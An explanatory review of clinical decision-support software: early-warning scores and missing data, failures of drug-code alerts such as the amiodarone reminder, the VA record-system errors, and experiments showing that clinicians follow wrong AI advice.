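Vital signs are more often missing when a patient's other readings are abnormal. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients at a British hospital. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a reading that should have led to an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. Software that fills gaps with normal values would therefore do so more often for patients who are more likely to need attention.

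In other settings, a missing measurement can be a good sign. A patient may have no lactate result because the doctor saw no reason to order the test. A model can learn what missing and extra measurements usually mean in a particular hospital, which will improve its predictions.

Researchers led by Columbia University developed the CONCERN Early Warning System, which relies on this kind of information. Nurses often notice that a patient looks pale or slightly confused before the vital signs change. According to University of Colorado Anschutz, a worried nurse then changes how they monitor the patient. The nurse may also write a comment in the record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely read these comments.

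The CONCERN system, described in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), counts how often nurses recorded vital signs, commented on them and wrote notes over the previous 12 hours. It also uses the content of the notes, the times of these actions, and whether nurses gave drugs prescribed "as needed" or withheld scheduled ones. A logistic regression combines these into a score, which appears as a color on the patient list. The developers set the cut-offs so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. Most others are green, and patients stay gray, with no score, until they have 12 hours of history.

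In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned wards to show the colors or not. According to CODEX Learning Hub, 74 wards in two health systems took part. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the trial lasted a year and included more than 60,000 patients. AMIA, a professional association for medical informatics, reports that patients on the wards with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They also went home more than half a day sooner on average and were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care.

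This is much stronger evidence than most early-warning tools have, because the trial was randomized and measured deaths. The rise in transfers also fits the claim that staff acted sooner. Even so, it is surprising that a colored icon would cut the risk of death by a third. The researchers randomized 74 wards rather than 60,000 individuals, which leaves more room for chance differences between the groups, so a second trial would be valuable. The published summaries also don't include how many patients deteriorated while their icon was green.

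Such a score is vulnerable because it depends on charting habits. Suppose nurses record vital signs three times in 12 hours for a stable patient and six times for one who worries them. The hospital then buys monitors that enter a full set every hour. Every patient now has at least 12 sets, so the score rates them all as worrying. If the developers raise the cut-off until only 2% to 3% of patients are red again, the number of sets will no longer show which patients worried the nurses.

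A staff shortage has the opposite effect. A nurse with too many patients may check a worrying one only three times, so the icon stays green. Late charting can also keep it green for an hour or two. Gleason says that charting varies between wards, and even between nurses on the same ward, so a model trained in one place may misclassify patients in another.

Software that cancels night checks would also interfere with CONCERN. Gleason lists taking vital signs in the middle of the night as one indication that a nurse is concerned. If a hospital stops routine night checks, a night reading becomes a stronger sign of concern than it was in the training data. Nurses will also appear unconcerned about patients whose checks the software has cancelled.

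A score based on nurses' attention could also reproduce unequal attention. If nurses check one group of patients less often than another, patients in the first group will get lower scores than equally sick patients in the second. Rossetti and colleagues say they tested the model for racial disparities and adjusted the scores for demographic disparities.

### COMPOSER: a model that can decline to score

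COMPOSER's developers, by contrast, tried to stop their model from learning from how often staff measure a patient, because that depends on each hospital's routines. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes two safeguards against poor data, one for old values and one for unfamiliar patients.

The first gives less weight to older values. If a measurement is *d* hours old, the model multiplies it by

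*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*k*²*d*/24))

where *k* is a number that the model learns separately for each type of measurement. A new reading has a weight of 1. With *k* = 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after 6 hours and 0.54 after 24. With *k* = 2, which would suit something that changes faster, it falls to 0.54 after 6 hours and 0.04 after 24.

Before this step, the software rescales every measurement so that 0 is the average, so multiplying an old reading by a weight below 1 moves it toward the average. An old, very fast pulse gradually stops raising the score, which prevents false alarms, but an old normal reading is already near the average and hardly changes. In the NEWS2 example, the morning's breathing rate of 18 would still look normal at any weight, so this safeguard does not help a patient who has deteriorated since the last check.

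The second safeguard is meant to catch such cases. The developers stored two sets of examples, one from past patients with sepsis and one from those without, and left out examples with too much missing data. The model measures how closely a new patient's data resemble each set, then calculates the share of examples in that set that are at least as unusual. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.

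Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER, a sepsis warning model, on emergency and intensive care patients in two health systems. The whole project included 515,720 patients. The model ran every hour for each patient but gave no score for about 20% of the hours for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In a typical group, only 1.1% of septic patients had no score throughout the period when a warning would have counted. The model also had 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, partly because hours without a score can't produce false alarms.

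The tests did not cover the patients with the least data, because the researchers excluded anyone whose pulse or blood pressure had not been recorded by the time predictions were due to start. They also say that the model is not optimized for ordinary wards, where staff take measurements less often than in intensive care.

Declining to score a patient protects them only if staff respond to the missing score. If staff treat it like a low score, the patient is no better off. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that heavy gaps in the data can produce a low score and false confidence. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious what a clinician should do with an indeterminate result, and suggest linking it to an action, such as ordering more laboratory tests. Experiments are needed to learn how clinicians react when a tool declines to score.

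*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by a relative 17% after two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. This was a quality improvement project rather than a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed. The figure also does not show how much the indeterminate label helped.

### Triage models tested without vital signs

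Triage software has fewer past readings to use when vital signs are missing, because most patients arrive with none from that day. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small language model to assign ESI levels at a children's hospital and then tested it with the vital signs removed. Its disagreement with the nurses' levels rose from 25.85% to 29.83%, or about 14 more of the 353 test visits.

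The small increase suggests that the rest of the triage note often conveys how sick a child is. But the researchers chose those visits for their complete records, including a physical examination and a medical history. In practice, a visit without vital signs may lack other information too, and the vital signs may be missing because the child was too distressed or too sick for staff to measure them. The disagreement rate also combines triage levels that were too high with those that were too low.

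In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that passes a case to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. The model makes one prediction from the measurements and another from the written notes, and its confidence depends partly on how well the two agree and on how much of the data is present. To score how complete the measurements are, the model learns a weight for each one and adds up the weights of those it has. If breathing rate had a weight of 3, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and pulse 2 each, and temperature 1, a patient with only a pulse and a temperature would score 3 out of 10. The developers also penalized undertriage more heavily than overtriage during training. They report that the model remained reliable on incomplete and conflicting data from a Boston emergency department.

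The completeness score measures whether a value is present, not how old it is. If the hospital's record system carries old readings forward before the data reach the model, the patient in the NEWS2 example gets 10 out of 10 for completeness. Any tool that can withhold a score needs the time of each measurement and data in which missing values are still blank, so the hospital has to make sure that no earlier program has filled in the gaps.

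### Readings that are recent but wrong

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device tends to read too high in patients with darker skin. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* (Luo and Lu, 2026) warns that automated triage can miss dangerously low oxygen for this reason. If a patient's true saturation is 91% but the device shows 94%, NEWS2 gives 1 point instead of 3, and the reading doesn't trigger the urgent review required for a score of 3 on any one measurement. Under ESI, a true saturation of 90% that reads as 93% would not prompt the nurse to reconsider the patient's level.

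None of the methods for handling gaps would detect a falsely normal oxygen saturation reading, since it is present, recent and plausible. Retraining may not help if the training records contain the same error. An arterial blood sample gives the true saturation, but staff are unlikely to take one when the number on the screen looks fine.

Luo and Lu also cite an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings. Black patients may therefore face both a device that understates their illness and staff who respond less to its readings.

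The choice of scoring scale can cause a similar error for a patient of any skin color. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for people with a form of chronic respiratory failure, whose target saturation is 88% to 92%. A saturation of 90% scores 3 on the ordinary scale and 0 on the second. If someone selects the second scale for the wrong patient, every later score will be too low until somebody notices. The Royal College of Physicians therefore reserves the second scale for patients whose condition has been confirmed by a blood gas test, and says a competent clinician should record the decision to use it.

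Nurses sometimes sense that an oximeter is wrong. Nogueira and Gleason's opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* cites research on patients whose oximeter readings looked normal when their oxygen was low. Nurses were 48% more likely to record that they had contacted a doctor or other provider in the four hours before such a reading. A score like CONCERN, which draws on nurses' behavior, might flag some of these patients when a score that relies on the oximeter would rate them as safe.

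## Contraindication warnings that stop working

An accurate vital sign can still mislead if the patient takes a drug that hides the usual signs of illness. Someone who is bleeding internally normally has a fast pulse, but a beta-blocker, a common drug for the heart and blood pressure, may keep it at 80 beats per minute. Triage software therefore needs contraindication flags, which are markers in a patient's record that a treatment or a lower triage level is unsafe. Most of these flags depend on lists of drug codes. Hospitals change those codes often, and a flag can stop working and go unnoticed for years.

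### Drugs that make normal vital signs less reassuring

Blood loss makes the body release adrenaline, which speeds up the heart, and beta-blockers weaken that effect. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of abdominal pain are bleeding internally. Among patients not on beta-blockers, 80% of those who are bleeding and 15% of the others have a pulse above 100, so a normal pulse lowers the risk of bleeding from 10% to about 2.5%. Among patients on beta-blockers, only 30% of those who are bleeding and 5% of the others have a pulse above 100, so a normal pulse lowers the risk only to about 7.6%. Software that interprets a normal pulse the same way in both groups will underestimate the risk for patients on beta-blockers.

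Steroids, transplant drugs and other treatments that suppress the immune system can prevent a fever, because fever is part of the immune response. If a patient on chemotherapy has a serious infection but a temperature of 37.2°C, the nurse or the program may not assign the level 2 that a fever would have justified.

Blood thinners don't change a patient's vital signs, but they make a minor head injury dangerous because even a small fall can cause bleeding inside the skull that is hard to stop. Pulse and blood pressure may stay normal until the blood presses on the brain.

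In all three situations, the software should not treat normal-looking vital signs as a reason to lower a patient's urgency level, though it may still lower the level for other reasons. Many older people take beta-blockers, and if the flag kept every one who came in with a sprained ankle at level 3, staff would soon ignore it. A program could rerun its calculation with a fast pulse in place of the recorded one, and suggest the less urgent level only if the result did not change.

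TriageGO's listed inputs do not include the patient's drugs, so the nurse has to think of the beta-blocker.

### The amiodarone reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced how a warning about the drug amiodarone failed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone controls irregular heartbeats, but it often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive. The hospital wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year, so its outpatient record system reminded doctors if a patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

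The rule behind the reminder identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

Doctors kept getting reminders for patients already taking amiodarone, because those patients' records still had the old code. Only patients who started the drug after the change had the new code, and they would not have triggered a reminder in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

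Suppose 1,000 patients have taken the drug for over a year, and a fifth of them leave the group each year as others join. From the second year on, the rule would lose about four patients a week. No doctor would notice, especially since each sees only a few of these patients.

Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, three years and three months after the code changed. He was demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several such systems and chose the amiodarone reminder as an example. It failed to appear for test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

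The researchers then charted the alert's firing rate, the number of times it appears each day. The rate declined slowly, which is easy to overlook, then jumped on the day of the repair. That jump is the clearest sign that anything had been wrong, and it appeared only because someone had already found the fault.

To estimate how many reminders were lost, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily counts from before and after the faulty period, allowing for growth over time and quiet weekends. The line predicted 33,293 reminders during the faulty period, but doctors got 23,519, so 9,774 (29%) were missing. Almost all of the loss must have come after the first year, when an average of about 12 reminders a day went missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times. The study did not establish how many of these patients developed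 thyroid disease that a test would have caught.

### Three more malfunctions and a survey

After this discovery, the researchers charted all 201 active alerts in the system. They described three more malfunctions.

| Alert | Cause | Alerts compared with the number expected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | 9,774 too few | 39 months |
| Lead test for 2-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 176,708 too few | 850 days |
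| Many reminders at once | Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Failure of a separate drug-classification service | 69,592 too many | 19 days |

Someone had added two conditions to the lead-test rule, one on the child's sex and one on smoking, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the reminder never appeared. The editor may have meant to change a different rule. The hospital's change log had no entry for this edit or for the later one that removed the conditions, and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to learn what had happened.

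The software upgrade had the opposite effect, adding reminders that didn't apply to the patient. One healthy 2-month-old boy's record filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately. Users also quickly reported that the antiplatelet alert had begun recommending drugs such as aspirin for patients who already took one. That fault took weeks to trace because it was in an outside service, which had stopped listing any drugs as antiplatelet after a server restarted.

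The two faults that produced too few alerts lasted more than two years each, while those that produced too many lasted days or weeks. The slow decline of the amiodarone reminder can't fully explain this difference, because the lead-test reminder stopped abruptly, removing about 208 alerts a day, and the research team still learned of it only from the chart.

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Changed codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 hospitals, as had upgrades of the record system. Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six from reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction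 before it reached users. The survey shows that these faults occur at more than one hospital, but the sample was small and self-selected, so it gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

### Eye drops, nasal sprays and faulty drug lists

An alert about a group of drugs needs a list of the drugs in that group. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose because a list or rule mishandled the drug's route (whether the patient swallows it, injects it or puts it in the eye).

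Several hospitals had an alert that suggested beta-blockers for heart patients who weren't taking one. The hospitals' lists of beta-blockers included timolol, which people with glaucoma use as eye drops. Patients who used the drops appeared to be taking a beta-blocker already, so the alert didn't appear. A reminder about drugs for quitting smoking failed in the same way when a nasal spray for dry eyes, containing the same ingredient as a stop-smoking pill, came on the market. A researcher discovered that fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

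Other faults caused false alarms. Cyclosporine capsules suppress the immune system after a transplant, and doctors must monitor the drug's level in the blood. An alert for this monitoring also appeared for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops, and users complained in the comment box. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a vaccine-scheduling tool misclassified people as having weakened immune systems if they had received a steroid injection in a joint.

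A faulty list can cause missed alerts or false alarms, depending on how the rule uses it. The Boston cases and the route cases together include an example of each combination.

| Fault in the list | Alert meant for patients who take the drug | Alert meant for patients who don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| A drug is missing | Missed alerts (amiodarone) | False alarms (antiplatelet drugs) |
| A drug is there by mistake | False alarms (cyclosporine eye drops) | Missed alerts (timolol eye drops) |

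A triage flag for patients on a certain type of drug is dangerous when its list of those drugs is incomplete. If the list of blood thinners lacks a new product, patients who take it will look safe to downgrade after a head injury. Wrongly including a drug causes only unnecessary caution.

This affects how hospitals should apply the researchers' main advice, to consider limiting lists to forms of a drug that reach the bloodstream. For a triage flag, a limit that is too strict is worse than none. In one of the nine malfunctions, a hospital's software warned doctors about patients on two blood thinners but ignored pairs of drugs with different routes, so it gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an injected blood thinner to someone who already took one by mouth. The researchers also suggest an automatic notice whenever a familiar drug appears in a new form, which would help with either kind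 of fault.

### Looking for alerts that have gone silent

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) covers 68 malfunctions from 14 US health care organizations. Thirty-three made alerts appear when they shouldn't, and 18 stopped them appearing when they should. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and seldom notice a missing alert. In one case, an alert on scans that had appeared more than 1,000 times a day stopped appearing for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring of the daily count revealed the fault.

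Firing-rate charts can reveal failures that users have missed. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) charted five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic's software. An expert reviewing the charts identified 21 alerts with unusual patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed. Eight had harmless explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine, partly because each edit to a rule had overwritten the previous version.

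One of the four concerned enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a form that recorded who was managing the treatment, so it put a dummy entry for the drug in the ordering list and built an alert that fired only when a doctor chose that entry. In 2015, pharmacy staff made a new list that contained the real entry instead. Monthly alerts fell from 60 or more to fewer than 10. The rest came from doctors who had saved the dummy entry in their favorites.

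The team also tried control limits, which automatically flag unusual counts. These caught 18 of the 19 odd patterns they could be used on, but also flagged 44 alerts in which the expert had seen nothing wrong.

A more recent method starts from the alerts that staff reject. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, using data from January to June 2023. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them, showed the most frequently overridden ones to a panel of more than 30 experts, and interviewed staff about one that the panel couldn't explain.

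Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. The alert that puzzled the panel warned when patients were not in the right kind of isolation for their infection, and its overrides had risen sharply in April 2023. The alert's logic was sound, but the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and bedside nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides thought checking isolation was not their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff.

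This is an efficient way to find alerts that waste people's time, and staff may be more likely to read useful alerts if fewer useless ones interrupt them. But staff can't override an alert that never appears, so this method would not have ranked the amiodarone reminder among the worst. It also leaves out warnings about drug interactions and allergies. To find alerts that have stopped appearing, a hospital has to chart how often every alert fires and investigate decreases as well as increases.

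### Four ways to lose a flag

A flag on a blood thinner can fail at four points, and each needs a different repair.

Staff may never record the drug. An unconscious patient can't list their medicines, and a new patient may have no record at the hospital. Staff at the Mayo Clinic most often overrode an alert that asked doctors to check an incoming patient's list of home medicines. They overrode it 99% of the time, partly because it appeared before pharmacists had finished their share of the work. Software can't fill in an incomplete list, but it can treat an unchecked list as unknown instead of assuming the patient takes nothing.

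A drug may be in the patient's record without that information reaching the tool. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been moving its hospitals to a new record system, and those that haven't moved yet still use the old one. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's report *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues* (2024), a coding error attached wrong drug identifiers to mail-order prescriptions as they passed from the new system to a shared database. Hospitals on the old system used that database to check new prescriptions for interactions, duplicates and allergies, so those checks could fail.

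The wrong identifiers dated back to October 2020, and staff discovered them on 31 March 2023. The supplier, Oracle Health, corrected the software a week later but not the data already sent. Investigators then found further errors in the transfer of drug and allergy data, and the VA counted about 250,000 patients as at risk. The supplier had tested whether data left the new system and reached the database, but not whether the data were correct when a doctor at a hospital still using the old system looked them up. The VA's Office of Inspector General lists all nine of its recommendations as closed by August 2025.

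MDedge describes a VA case in which a patient eventually found an active order for the steroid prednisone on their phone and then went to a local emergency department. Steroids can hide a fever, so a triage program without a record of that order would have had no basis for discounting a normal temperature.

A rule can also stop matching a drug that is in the record and reaches the tool, as happened with amiodarone and enoxaparin. Hospitals can catch this by testing every rule on made-up patients after any change to codes or software, including rules that nobody meant to change. In one of the 68 malfunctions, an analyst running such tests before a new hospital joined the system found that a sepsis alert did not appear when it should have.

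Finally, staff may see a flag and override it, often correctly. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 43 overridden alerts about drug pairs that doctors should not combine. They found that none had led to harm, though with so few cases the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%. Overrides are recorded, so the hospital can count them and read the reasons. The other three failures leave nothing on the screen, and staff may assume the patient has no such risk.

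### From fixed rules to AI models

The Boston alerts were if-then rules written by people, not AI, and a programmer could read a rule and find the wrong code. None of the malfunctions described here involved a triage program, so it is an inference that one could fail in the same way.

This inference is fairly safe because a statistical model usually receives a patient's drugs as codes too. If its developers trained it when code 40 meant amiodarone, it treats a patient with code 7099 as someone who doesn't take the drug. The sepsis models that lost accuracy after the 2015 change of diagnosis codes had a similar problem.

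The fault would be harder to see in a model than in a rule, because a broken rule gives no alert, while a model with a missing input still scores every patient. Suppose a triage model puts the risk of critical illness at 7% for a patient who has fallen and takes a blood thinner, with 4 percentage points coming from the drug. That is above the hospital's 5% cut-off for level 2. If the pharmacy then changes the drug's code and the model no longer receives the drug as an input, the same patient scores 3% and the model recommends level 3. A chart of the model's total output would look normal, because it makes as many recommendations a day as before and only a few patients move to a lower level.

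A chart of the model's inputs would show the fault much sooner. If 12% of patients over 65 have a blood-thinner code in one week and 2% in the next, the drug data are almost certainly wrong. Analysts found two of the 68 malfunctions by watching inputs. In one, prescriptions for a brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine suddenly dropped because doctors had switched to a new brand that the monitoring rule did not include.

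### The dialysis patient in Nevada

A missing flag can also make a correct warning dangerous. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with very low blood pressure. The hospital's AI flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told her nurse, Adam Hart, to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as protocol required.

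When Hart examined the patient, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing. Failing kidneys can't remove extra fluid well, so a large dose could have collected in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, the kind of deference to software that researchers have studied in experiments. Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

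Accounts of the treatment differ. An earlier news report, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, says the doctor's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. Both versions rest largely on Hart's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. In both, the nurse objected because of the patient's kidneys, and the patient did not get the standard large dose.

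The error came from an upgrade in urgency rather than a downgrade, and the upgrade may have been right. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure needs attention quickly, though it is unclear from either account whether she had sepsis. The mistake was to attach a standard treatment to the alert without checking for kidney failure. Dialysis may have been missing from her record, or it may have been recorded there without the information reaching the alert or the protocol. The published accounts don't establish which happened, and each problem would need a different fix.

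Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A dialysis catheter is easier to record than either, but in this case the nurse supplied the missing fact, and he could do so because the alert had sent him to the patient's bedside. If the software had wrongly lowered her urgency instead, she might have stayed in the waiting room with the catheter hidden under her clothes.

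## Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers have run experiments to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice. They give clinicians cases with known correct answers, add a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and compare the resulting decisions with those made with better advice or no advice.

### Early warning at Ohio State

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran the experiment most similar to early-warning monitoring on a hospital ward at Ohio State University, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

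Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. In some cases they also saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting the relevant data, or both. Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the rest.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

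A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured changes in concern against the gap between emergency and non-emergency patients when nurses had no AI. For example, if unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for the others, the gap is 3 points. If a falsely low prediction then cuts their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the loss is 100%, and they worry about that patient no more than about a non-emergency patient. A 120% loss would lower the rating to 3.4.

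At the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, nurses would break even on average if the predictions were right about 64% of the time. A tool could easily exceed that accuracy and still lead nurses to ignore a few patients in danger, so average performance is a poor test of safety.

The result is more worrying because nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm struggled with. In principle, nurses with AI should have caught its mistakes in those cases. Instead, they rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

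Annotations alone had the same kind of effect as predictions, but weaker. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Rayo says the solid red bar that displayed the prediction "swept everything else away". Participants saw only ten cases, though, so the figures for the most misleading predictions must come from very few patients.

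### Automation bias, justified reliance and alert fatigue

Following a wrong recommendation is not always a sign of bias. Suppose a nurse sorts patients correctly into urgent and non-urgent 80% of the time, a program does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the program will be right about 18 of them. If the nurse has no way to tell the 18 from the other 8, following the program every time gives the best results. It raises the nurse's accuracy to 90%, even though eight correct judgments are replaced with wrong ones.

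That is justified reliance. It becomes automation bias when the nurse follows the program despite other evidence that should have identified some of those eight patients, such as grey skin or a pulse that has climbed for three hours. The Ohio State participants had such evidence on the screen.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) distinguishes helpful changes of mind from harmful ones. Medical experts estimated whether a value in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. They switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. These switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, a net increase of nine errors.

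The reported rate of automation bias was about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a correct answer. Excluding those cases, the rate must therefore be higher than 7%. Time pressure left the rate about the same but was associated with larger errors.

*Do as AI say* found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human colleague, so the effect is not limited to advice from computers. Physicians with less expertise in the task were more likely to agree with the advice.

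The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a system's incorrect advice and overlooking a problem that the system fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, found evidence of both. Clinicians reading medical images were much less accurate when an AI made wrong suggestions and when it missed a cancer.

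Clinicians also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

Alert fatigue is another reason staff reject good advice. After answering many false alarms, they start dismissing alerts without reading them, including correct ones. A tired nurse can dismiss an alert about one patient and, on the same night, assume that another is safe because no alert has appeared. Raising the cut-off for alerts reduces fatigue by reducing false alarms, but it also leaves more patients without an alert, which staff may mistake for a sign that those patients are safe.

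### Physicians trained to question the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

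Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Viewing the AI's answer was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups viewed it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

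These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, scores on them fell by about 23 points, twice the raw difference.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from correct advice. Suppose unaided physicians would have scored 75% on those three cases, correct advice raises that to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it to 62%. Harm from wrong advice would then account for only 13 of the 23 points. The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after a 20-hour course, but weak evidence of how much worse they perform than they would with no advice.

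### Explanations, softer wording and warning lights

An experiment in Vienna, like the Ohio State annotations, gives little support to many developers' hope that clinicians will spot a bad recommendation if the software explains it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the chance that each of 59 critically ill ward patients would survive if admitted to intensive care. They then saw a computer's estimate, with or without an explanation, and gave a final estimate of their own.

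The researchers calculated the weight each physician put on the advice:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a physician starts with an estimate of 60%, is advised 30% and settles on 50%, they have moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.33. The median weight in the experiment was also 0.33. Physicians did not change their estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest the typical physician moved about halfway to the advised figure.

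Physicians gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation was largely fake, since the researchers had generated the importance of each factor at random. Several months later, the physicians who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4, so an explanation can apparently increase trust without containing any real information.

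The physicians also decided whether to admit each patient to intensive care or provide palliative care, and small changes in estimated survival could change that decision. In the study's statistical model, a patient with an estimated survival chance of 50.6% had an even chance of admission, and each extra point of estimated survival raised the odds of admission by 16%. If the computer's advice lowers that patient's estimate by 4 points, the median shift in the study, the chance of admission falls from 50% to about 36%. The decisions were simulated, and the experiment was not designed to test wrong advice, so it measures the advice's influence rather than automation bias.

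Changing the form of the advice may work better than explaining it. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

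For triage, this suggests displaying "pulse rising for three hours" instead of "level 2". But a display that sways clinicians less toward a wrong level probably also sways them less toward the right one. The annotations at Ohio State are consistent with this.

Another remedy is to warn clinicians which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

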